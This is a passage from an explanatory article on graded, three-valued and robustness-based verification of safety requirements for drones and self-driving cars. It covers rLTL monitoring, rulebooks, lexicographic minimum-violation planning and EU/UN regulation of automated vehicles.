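Tabuada and Neider designed rLTL mainly for requirements of the form "if the environment satisfies an assumption, the system satisfies a guarantee", such as "if the air is always calm, the drone is always safe". In ordinary logic, a single gust makes the assumption false and the whole requirement true, so the drone could stay against the wall forever without violating it. rLTL uses the residuum as its "if ... then", the same operation that Fitting's rule applies to weighted transitions. The requirement is fully true only if the guarantee's value is at least as high as the assumption's.

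| Air | What the drone must achieve |
|---|---|
| always calm | always safe |
| gusty only finitely often | unsafe at most finitely often |
| calm and gusty infinitely often | safe infinitely often |
| calm only finitely often | safe at least once |
| never calm | nothing |

A small breach of the assumption therefore excuses only a small breach of the guarantee. If the breach of the guarantee is larger, the requirement takes the guarantee's value. For example, if there is one gust but the drone is unsafe again and again, the value is 0011, which means that the drone still keeps returning to safety.

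This makes the rLTL requirement stricter than the ordinary one, which would be true in that example. Tabuada and Neider stated that the first digit always agrees with ordinary logic. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) found that this fails for formulas with "if ... then". An engineer who wants the ordinary verdict from the first digit has to rewrite "if p then q" as "not p, or q".

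The five values also give sensible results for a common kind of requirement, "whenever the battery is low, the drone eventually charges". A run with value 0111 satisfies a weaker version, in which the drone must charge infinitely often if the battery is low infinitely often. At 0011, the drone must charge infinitely often only if the battery stays low from some point on. Computer scientists already knew these two conditions as strong and weak fairness, and Tabuada and Neider take their appearance as evidence that the five values are natural.

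Unlike robustness for STL, rLTL can also grade finite models using ordinary model checking. *Being Correct Is Not Enough* (Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues, 2021) compares the sizes of the automata that a model checker has to build for a formula with n distinct subformulas. The bound on size grows like 2ⁿ for ordinary LTL and 5ⁿ for rLTL, but like 3ⁿ for a large class of rLTL formulas that includes the most important patterns used in practice. For ten subformulas, these powers are 1,024, about 9.8 million and 59,049.

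However, the grades are very coarse. One brief breach and a million breaches get the same value, 0111, as long as they eventually stop. Anevlavis and colleagues acknowledge that the logic distinguishes only between zero, finitely many and infinitely many violations. It also does not distinguish between violating one assumption and violating several.

In LTL[F], a logic by Shaull Almagor, Udi Boker and Orna Kupferman, the designer defines quality by supplying a set F of functions on the numbers from 0 to 1, as Anevlavis and colleagues describe it. Each property then gets a value in that range. A weighted average is a natural choice of function. If "always safe" counts for three quarters and "photographs the wall" for one quarter, a safe flight without a photograph gets 0.75. A related logic discounts goals that the system reaches late. With a discount of 10% per step, reaching the charger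 after three steps is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. This approach is more flexible than rLTL, but the grades are only as meaningful as the weights. Tabuada and Neider add that LTL[F] uses the lower value for "and", with no demonstration that this suits quality better than the product or Łukasiewicz's operation.

### Verdicts on a run that is still going on

A monitor checks a run still in progress. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart proposed a three-valued method that considers every way the run could continue. The verdict is true if all continuations satisfy the property, false if none does, and otherwise unknown. The method resembles the thorough semantics of Bruns and Godefroid, with continuations in place of complete refinements.

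Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart also extended their three-valued semantics to four values. The four-valued version replaces "unknown" with "potentially true" or "potentially false", depending roughly on whether the run would satisfy the property if it ended now.

| Readings so far | "Eventually cooled" | "Always cooled" |
|---|---|---|
| hot, hot | unknown (potentially false) | false |
| cooled, cooled | true | unknown (potentially true) |
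| cooled, hot | true | false |

True and false are final, but the two "potential" values can change. These potential values are useful for deciding what to do next. For example, if "eventually cooled" is potentially false for a battery, an operator may wait before charging it without treating it as broken.

For some properties, the verdict never becomes final. "Whenever the battery is hot, it cools later" is potentially false after each hot reading and potentially true after each cooled one, so its three-valued verdict always stays unknown. A property is monitorable if every unfinished run has some continuation that leads to a final verdict. The battery property is not monitorable, because a later reading can always change the outcome.

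Mascle and colleagues tested whether rLTL helps with such properties. Their monitor outputs 0, 1 or a question mark for each of the four digits. In their example, a drone must always fly stably but takes off in wind. Before take-off the output is ????. When the drone wobbles, the output becomes 0???, because "always stable" is now false. Once the drone has steadied, the output is 0??1, because the drone has been stable at least once. An ordinary monitor would output "false" at the first wobble and still output "false" after the drone steadied.

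They ran the comparison on 97 formulas that Bauer and colleagues had used, which follow common patterns in software specifications.

| | Ordinary three-valued monitor | rLTL monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Monitorable formulas | 54 of 97 | 97 of 97 |
| Largest monitor | 6 states | 8 states |
| Typical time to build | about 0.1 s | about 2.6 s |

The rLTL monitor had more distinct outputs for 76 of the 97 formulas and the same number for the other 21. For the 54 formulas that both methods could monitor, the rLTL monitors were about 1.5 times as large on average. They also took longer to build, but this hardly matters because engineers build a monitor once, before deployment.

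An rLTL monitor needs to settle only one digit to count as a success, so the result of 97 out of 97 is weaker than it looks. An ordinary monitor can never settle "the drone is stable again and again", and an rLTL monitor can settle only the last digit, once the drone has been stable for the first time. For "always stable", the rLTL monitor can settle the first and last digits but never the middle two, because no finite flight can show whether the breaches will stop. During a flight, it therefore can't distinguish finitely many breaches of this property from infinitely many, although that distinction is the main attraction of rLTL for models. The output 0??1 also doesn't show whether the drone is stable now. Mascle and colleagues suggest giving the latest readings a special role in future versions.

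rLTL monitoring isn't always better, either. Mascle and colleagues construct a formula that is always true, and so trivial for an ordinary monitor, but unmonitorable in rLTL. Putting "not" in front of a monitorable rLTL formula can also make it unmonitorable.

### Intervals of possible robustness

An STL monitor can give a range for the final robustness instead of "unknown". It calculates the range by filling in the missing readings first with the worst possible values and then with the best. Suppose the rule is again "always at least 2 m" over four readings, and the room limits clearance to between 0 and 10 m. Every margin then lies between −2 and 8.

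| Readings taken | Flight A | Flight B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 to 1.0 | −2 to 3.0 |
| 2 | −2 to 0.6 | −2 to 3.0 |
| 3 | −2 to 0.1 | −2 to −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

If the whole interval is above zero, the property is true. If it is all below zero, as for flight B after the third reading, the property is false and no later reading can change that. An interval that includes both positive and negative numbers means "unknown", but its endpoints are still informative. After three readings, flight A can end with a margin of at most 10 cm, so an operator might already slow the drone down. For "eventually", the other end of the interval moves, because each good reading raises the lowest possible result.

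Knowing how the drone moves narrows the intervals. If clearance can't change by more than 1 m between readings, flight A's fourth reading must be at least 1.1 m, and the interval after three readings is −0.9 to 0.1. An interval that relies on such a limit is wrong if somebody walks in front of the drone and the clearance drops by more than the limit.

Properties about the past don't need intervals, because the monitor already has all the readings. *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness* (2014) uses a logic with both past and future operators. "The drone has kept 2 m of clearance for the last ten readings" has an exact robustness as soon as the tenth reading arrives. A property like this is often a good replacement for "always" in a warning system, although it can't predict a breach.

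### Sensor error and learned components

These numbers come from the recorded signal, and the rangefinder may be wrong. The argument about small changes also covers measurement error. If no reading is off by more than 5 cm, flight A's true robustness lies between 0.05 and 0.15, so the drone certainly obeyed the rule at the moments of measurement. If readings can be off by 20 cm, it lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and the verdict should be "unknown". During a flight, the monitor can widen its interval at both ends by the largest possible error.

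This requires a firm limit on the error. A rangefinder's manufacturer may supply one, but finding one for a neural network that estimates distance from camera images is much harder. The network might be accurate to a few centimetres in ordinary light but miss a glass door. The robustness calculated from its estimates would then be well above zero just before the collision. In tests, engineers should therefore measure clearance with a separate instrument.

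A neural network may also steer the drone, and developers often train such networks to maximise robustness. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, give two reasons why a trained network may still violate the property. Training can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not good enough, and a controller that satisfies the property on its training data may fail from a new starting point or in new surroundings. Their method constrains the controller during both training and operation, which guarantees the property as long as the controller can meet the constraints. The method does not cover properties with "until", "or" or nested temporal operators, and it needs equations for the robot's motion.

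Without such a guarantee, engineers can use test flights to estimate a lower bound on robustness. If the lowest robustness in 299 independent tests is +0.1, they can be 95% confident that at least 99% of flights under the same conditions will score +0.1 or more. Each test has a 99% chance of missing the worst 1% of possible flights, so the chance that all 299 miss it is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. If at least one test falls in that worst 1%, the other 99% of flights all score at least as high as the lowest test.

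The calculation treats the drone as a black box, so it works whether a network perceives, steers or does both. But it assumes that later flights take place under the same conditions as the tests. Tests in daylight support no conclusion about flights at night, and engineers have to start testing again after they retrain the network. If they try several controllers and keep the one with the best score, they need fresh flights to test it.

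The bound also does not limit how bad the remaining 1% of flights can be. They might miss the 2 m rule by a centimetre or hit the wall. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) examines the risk attached to robustness when a system behaves randomly. One common risk measure averages the worst outcomes, here the robustness of the worst 1% of flights. It would distinguish the two cases, but estimating it well takes many more than 299 flights, since only about three of those would be in the worst 1%.

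## Using graded and three-valued verdicts in safety requirements

A verdict is useful for safety only if it helps someone decide whether to accept a design, reject it, restrict where and when it can operate, or investigate further. Suppose a drone must always keep 2 m of clearance. The engineer may have any of these results.

| Result | What it guarantees | Assumptions | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
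| "yes" on a complete model | the drone keeps 2 m on every run | the model includes every possible move, and its labels are correct | accept for the modelled conditions |
| "true" on a may/must model | the same, however the open questions turn out | the may list omits nothing that can happen, and the definite labels are correct | accept for the modelled conditions |
| "false" on a may/must model | the drone can come closer than 2 m | the transitions on the offending path certainly exist | reject, and use the path to find the fault |
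| "unknown" on a may/must model | nothing either way | – | investigate the doubtful transition, or restrict the drone so that it can't occur |
| 0.7 on a weighted model | no path that uses only transitions heavier than 0.3 breaks the rule | the weights are right, and the checker uses the implication rule | find the transition that set the value and investigate it |
| +0.1 on one run | this flight kept 2 m at every reading, and so would any flight less than 10 cm away from it | the readings are accurate | count one passed test and fly more |

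Only a verdict of "yes" or "true" is enough by itself to accept the design, because it covers every run. The value 0.7 indicates a doubt but doesn't show whether that doubt is tolerable.

Restricting the drone's operation is often the easiest response to "unknown". If the building manager agrees to switch the ventilation off during flights, the engineer can delete the arrow from h to n without measuring any gusts, and the verdict becomes "true". The approval then depends on the ventilation being off, so somebody has to make sure that it is.

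### Setting the threshold

A graded result needs a threshold before it can lead to a decision. When the grade is a margin in metres, an engineer can calculate the threshold. If the rangefinder can be wrong by 5 cm and the wind can push the drone 10 cm off the tested path, a flight needs a robustness above 0.15 m to cover both. A flight with a robustness of +0.1 m obeyed the rule according to its readings but fails this stricter test.

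There is no similar calculation for the 0.7 threshold. If a company accepts values of 0.7 and above, it tolerates a gust of weight 0.3 but not one of weight 0.31, although nobody can measure the difference. An engineer who needs an approval could get it by lowering the weight by 0.01. It is therefore sensible to fix the threshold before anyone sees the results, and to have someone other than the engineer choose the weights.

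Critics of graded requirements object that a threshold such as 0.7 is a policy choice presented as a technical result. The 2 m clearance in the original rule was also a policy choice, but people outside the project can discuss that distance, while few of them could discuss a threshold of 0.7.

### When every design fails

Grades are most useful when a yes-or-no verdict would be the same for every candidate. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) sets out 19 rules for a car, from avoiding collisions with pedestrians to passenger comfort, each with a score for how badly a run breaks it. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues tested two driving programs in a simulator, one that follows a given path using fixed control rules and one that learned to drive by trial and error. The tests used 200 ordinary traffic scenarios and 27 near-accidents reconstructed from collision reports filed in California,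 with 30 variations of each.

Their overall grade, the error value, is the sum of the weights of all the rules a run breaks. A rule ranked above m others has the weight 2ᵐ, so in a strict ranking each rule outweighs all the rules below it together. Chang and colleagues scale the result so that breaking every rule gives 1. The table shows the scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists.

| Scenarios | Program | Runs that broke at least one rule | Average error value |
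|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | fixed rules | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| ordinary | learned | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| near-accident | fixed rules | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| near-accident | learned | 96.5% | 0.252 |

In the near-accidents, both programs almost always broke some rule, so the yes-or-no figures barely separate them, but the fixed-rule program's average error value was nearly twice the learned program's. In ordinary traffic, the fixed-rule program completed almost a quarter of its runs without breaking any rule, and the learned program only 3%. The averages hardly show this difference, so an engineer would want both measures.

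Averages also hide the worst cases. The fixed-rule program averaged 0.127 in ordinary traffic, but it scored 0.979 in its worst run, where it broke nearly every rule. The error value also ignores the size of each breach, so missing a clearance limit by 1 cm counts as much as missing it by 1 m.

### Near misses and the search for failures

Suppose that over four weeks the drone's smallest weekly margin falls from 0.6 to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.05 m. Every flight passes the 2 m rule, so a yes-or-no record shows four good weeks. The margins show that something is getting worse, perhaps a worn motor, early enough to repair it before the drone breaks the rule.

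A test program can use the same information to look for failures. If a slightly later gust lowers the margin from 0.6 to 0.2, the program tries an even later one, whereas a plain "pass" wouldn't show it what to try next. Chang and colleagues' tests use each result this way to choose the next variation. The failures they found include two different ones in a scenario where the car drives straight on while an oncoming vehicle turns left. In one run the car hit the other vehicle. In another it swerved out of the way but left the drivable area and ended up on the wrong side of the road.

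The reported tests don't include a search without this guidance, so they don't show how much the scores helped. A search that finds no failure also doesn't prove that none exists, because it may have stopped at a low positive margin while a different kind of run would have failed.

### Rules that cannot all be kept

When a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo car in Austin, the car swerved into the next lane and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. The car was required to stay in its lane and to avoid the rider, but it couldn't do both. A checker that only reports whether a run meets every requirement would return "false" whether the car swerved or hit the rider.

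*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) deals with such conflicts by ranking the rules. Each rule r gives every possible outcome x a number r(x), which is 0 if the outcome obeys the rule and grows with the severity of the breach. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the number could be the time the car spends above it. For collisions with people, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes as hard as possible. No outcome is ruled out completely, because sometimes all the available ones are bad.

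A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority, which may leave some rules unranked against each other. An outcome x is at least as good as y if, whenever x does worse on some rule, it does better on a more important one:

$$\forall r:\; r(x) > r(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists r' > r:\; r'(x) < r'(y).$$

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that can take four paths near an obstacle.

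| Path | Blocked | Leaves its lane | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| c | no | yes | no | second longest |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Suppose not being blocked matters most, length matters least, and the lane and clearance rules fall in between, with neither ranked above the other. Path a is then the worst, and c is better than d because it is shorter. The rulebook leaves b and c unranked. Path b is chosen if the lane rule is ranked above clearance, and c if clearance is ranked higher.

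The approach is also most open to criticism here, because somebody has to choose the order of priority. Censi and colleagues think national regulations should ideally set the priorities after public debate. They used rulebooks in the self-driving cars they were developing at the company nuTonomy, but their published examples are simplified and include no accident rates.

### Do people agree with the ranking?

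Chang and colleagues compared a ranking of this kind with human judgement. They put their rules into groups, with collision and other critical safety rules at the top. They then tested the ranking on a public dataset in which people had chosen between pairs of possible car paths in 92 scenarios. The ranking agreed with the majority choice for 80.9% of pairs. The best machine-learning model trained on these choices reached 82.3%, and the median individual agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

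Adapting the order of the groups to each scenario raised agreement to 86%. This figure is probably too high, because the adapted orders seem to have been scored on the same choices used to find them. In one of the adapted scenarios, several pedestrians came close to the car. The original ranking put swerving to restore clearance above holding course, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the breach.

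The exact wording of a rule also affected the results. The original rule required the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road. When Chang and colleagues required this only of the car's centre, the preferred path changed for 69 pairs and agreement fell by two percentage points. Scoring clearance by the sum of all breaches instead of the worst one changed the preferred path for only six pairs.

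A ranking can agree closely with people's preferences and still be unsafe, since people can prefer a dangerous path because it looks smoother.

### Breaking the least important rules first

A planner can use such a ranking while driving. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for situations where no path obeys every rule. It compares paths lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words. It chooses the path with the smaller breach of the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break a tie.

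If paths are compared on a less important rule only when they tie on the more important ones, the less important rules become almost irrelevant, because exact ties are rare. If two paths have breaches of 3.005 and 3.006 on the top rule, the first wins even if its breach of the second rule is 100 and the other path's is 2. Halder and colleagues therefore sort the breaches of each rule into levels and treat breaches on the same level as equal.

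Levels also allow the planner to combine all the rules into one number. In an example with a broken-down vehicle in the lane, the order is collision, progress, lane keeping. Collision has the levels 0 and 1, progress 0 to 6, and lane keeping 0 to 3. The combined cost is

$$s = 32\,c_{\text{collision}} + 4\,c_{\text{progress}} + c_{\text{lane}}.$$

The two less important rules can contribute at most 4 × 6 + 3 = 27, so they can never outweigh a collision, and lane keeping can never outweigh a level of progress.

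| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes the vehicle and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The planner leaves the lane briefly because lane keeping is the least important rule. A drawback of using levels is that the planner may commit a somewhat larger breach of an important rule, if the breach stays within the same level, to do better on a less important one.

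Halder and colleagues tested the planner with 12 rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with the usual method, which minimises the breach of the top rule, fixes that result, and then moves on to the next rule. Using the same underlying search, the usual method found no path in 51.3% of the scenarios. In the rest, both methods found paths of nearly the same quality, but the new planner took 0.38 s on average and the usual method took 4.9 s. The simulated car was meant to replan every 0.2 s, so the tested version would still be too slow for a real car at that rate. Halder and colleagues have not yet tested it on the road.

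### How a good score can hide a serious breach

Many driving benchmarks add up weighted scores for safety, progress and comfort, so a good score for one can compensate for a bad score for another. If a collision subtracts 100 points and each minute of smooth flight adds one, two hours of smooth flight outweigh a collision. Averaging has a similar effect. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a common averaging method combines a robustness of −100 for one rule and 0.1 for another into −50, which halves the apparent size of the violation.

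A poorly chosen grade can also make a planner behave badly. In a simulation by Halder and colleagues, a car at an intersection had to move aside for an ambulance. The car drove off the road and didn't return when the grade measured only how long a breach lasted, but it moved aside and then went back to its lane when the grade combined distance and duration.

Combining hard limits with graded preferences best answers these objections. The hard limits are yes-or-no requirements that no other score can offset, and engineers use the grades only to choose among the options that meet them. For the drone, an engineer could require "true" for "never touches a wall" and then prefer the design with the largest clearance.

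Halder and colleagues treat their two most important rules as yes-or-no, including the one against collisions, and grade the other ten. But a yes-or-no collision rule makes all collisions equal. If a collision is unavoidable, the planner chooses between hitting something at 10 km/h and at 50 km/h according to less important rules, such as keeping to the schedule. Censi and colleagues' energy measure avoids this problem. It seems best to grade breaches of a hard limit as well, but never let compliance with less important rules compensate for them.

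Even the top-ranked rule isn't guaranteed to hold, because the planner will break it if it finds no alternative. Halder and colleagues therefore suggest that a human safety operator or an automatic verification system approve each planned breach. If approval is refused, the car performs a separate fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

### Behaviour outside the model

A degree of truth doesn't account for behaviour that the model leaves out. If nobody thought of the ventilation shaft, the weighted model has no arrow from h to n, and "always safe" gets the value 1. A yes-or-no check of the same model would be no better, since it would return "true". Three-valued models have a small advantage because engineers can record a doubt in them without estimating its size, but this doesn't help with problems that nobody has thought of.

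Tumova and colleagues point out that many formal methods for robots assume a perfect model of the robot and its surroundings, an assumption that fails in practice. Any approval that depends on a model should therefore come with checks during operation. If the drone moves from its hover towards the wall, for instance, the engineer has to withdraw a verdict based on a model in which it couldn't.

### What regulators accept

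*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the European Union. It is in force in an amended version dating from March 2026. Under the 2022 text, a manufacturer must show that its vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk", which means that the overall risk is no higher than with a human driver in comparable conditions. Authorities check the manufacturer's safety concept, audit how it manages safety, and run tests. The manufacturer must also report on the vehicle's performance after approval.

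Some of the tests have numerical limits. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision as long as the time to collision at that moment is above

$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where v is the difference in speed, β the maximum braking, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time that the brakes take to reach full force. For an ordinary car this gives 0.94 s at a difference of 30 km/h and 1.64 s at 60 km/h. The limit follows from how quickly a vehicle can brake, so it is a good example of a threshold that engineers can justify. A car passes whether it stops 5 m or 5 cm short of the other vehicle.

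When a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the vehicle has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. Like Censi and colleagues' energy measure, this requirement accounts for the severity of a collision, but it again sets a pass/fail threshold. The regulation also restricts how a manufacturer may rank its rules. Protecting human life must come first, and the safety of people outside the vehicle may not rank below that of people inside.

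Manufacturers choose their own acceptance criteria for the overall risk. The European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a possible value, or one death in ten million hours. Testing alone can hardly establish such a rate, because 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or some 3,400 years of non-stop driving by one vehicle. Manufacturers therefore need other evidence, including simulations, which they have to show are credible. A weighted verdict of 0.7 can't replace the risk rate, because it isn't a probability.

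On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for automated driving systems (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The regulation relies more on argument than on fixed tests. Each country still has to put it into effect through its own regulatory process (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). China is preparing more detailed mandatory standards that build on it (Xinhua, *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026).

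A second set of rules, draft UN Regulation No. 185, isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes what the global regulation requires of manufacturers: a safety management system; testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads; monitoring after the vehicles are on sale; and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe. According to GlobalAutoRegs' session report, Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that both drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

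Older safety standards apply grades to hazards rather than to verdicts. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic faults in road vehicles, grades hazards from A to D and requires more rigorous evidence for higher grades. For aircraft software, DO-333 accepts formal proofs if the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. A three-valued checker can be sound because it can return "unknown". But if a check accepts a truth value of 0.7 as good enough, it isn't a sound way to establish the yes-or-no claim that the drone always keeps a distance of 2 m.

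All of these regulations and standards use pass criteria, risk rates and reasoned arguments, rather than degrees of truth, to decide whether a system is acceptable. Graded results could still support a safety case, for example by showing how close the tests came to failure. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding "leading safety performance indicators" to the UN rules, according to a GlobalAutoRegs listing. These indicators are meant to reveal problems before accidents happen, and a shrinking margin before failure would be a natural candidate.

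### Choosing an approach

1. Write down the decision that the verdict has to support and who will make it.
2. Separate the hard limits from the preferences.
3. For each hard limit, check a may/must model and require "true". If the verdict is "unknown", investigate the doubt or restrict the drone. If the system is too complex to model, test it and claim only what the tests support.
4. For preferences, use a grade with a physical unit where possible, rank the rules, and set any threshold before seeing the results.
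5. If the requirement is a rate, such as deaths per hour, use probabilities instead of weights.
6. During operation, monitor the assumptions behind each accepted verdict.

Several signs suggest that the choice was wrong:

- Every possible grade would lead to the same decision, so a yes or no would have been enough.
- "Unknown" verdicts turn into approvals as a deadline approaches, without any new evidence.
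- Most accepted designs score just above the threshold, which suggests that engineers are working towards the number.
- A change in one weight that nobody could measure reverses the decision.
- The less important rules never affect the planner's choice, probably because the levels of the top rules are too fine.
- Flights with good scores still lead to incident reports, so either the score measures the wrong thing or the model leaves something out.
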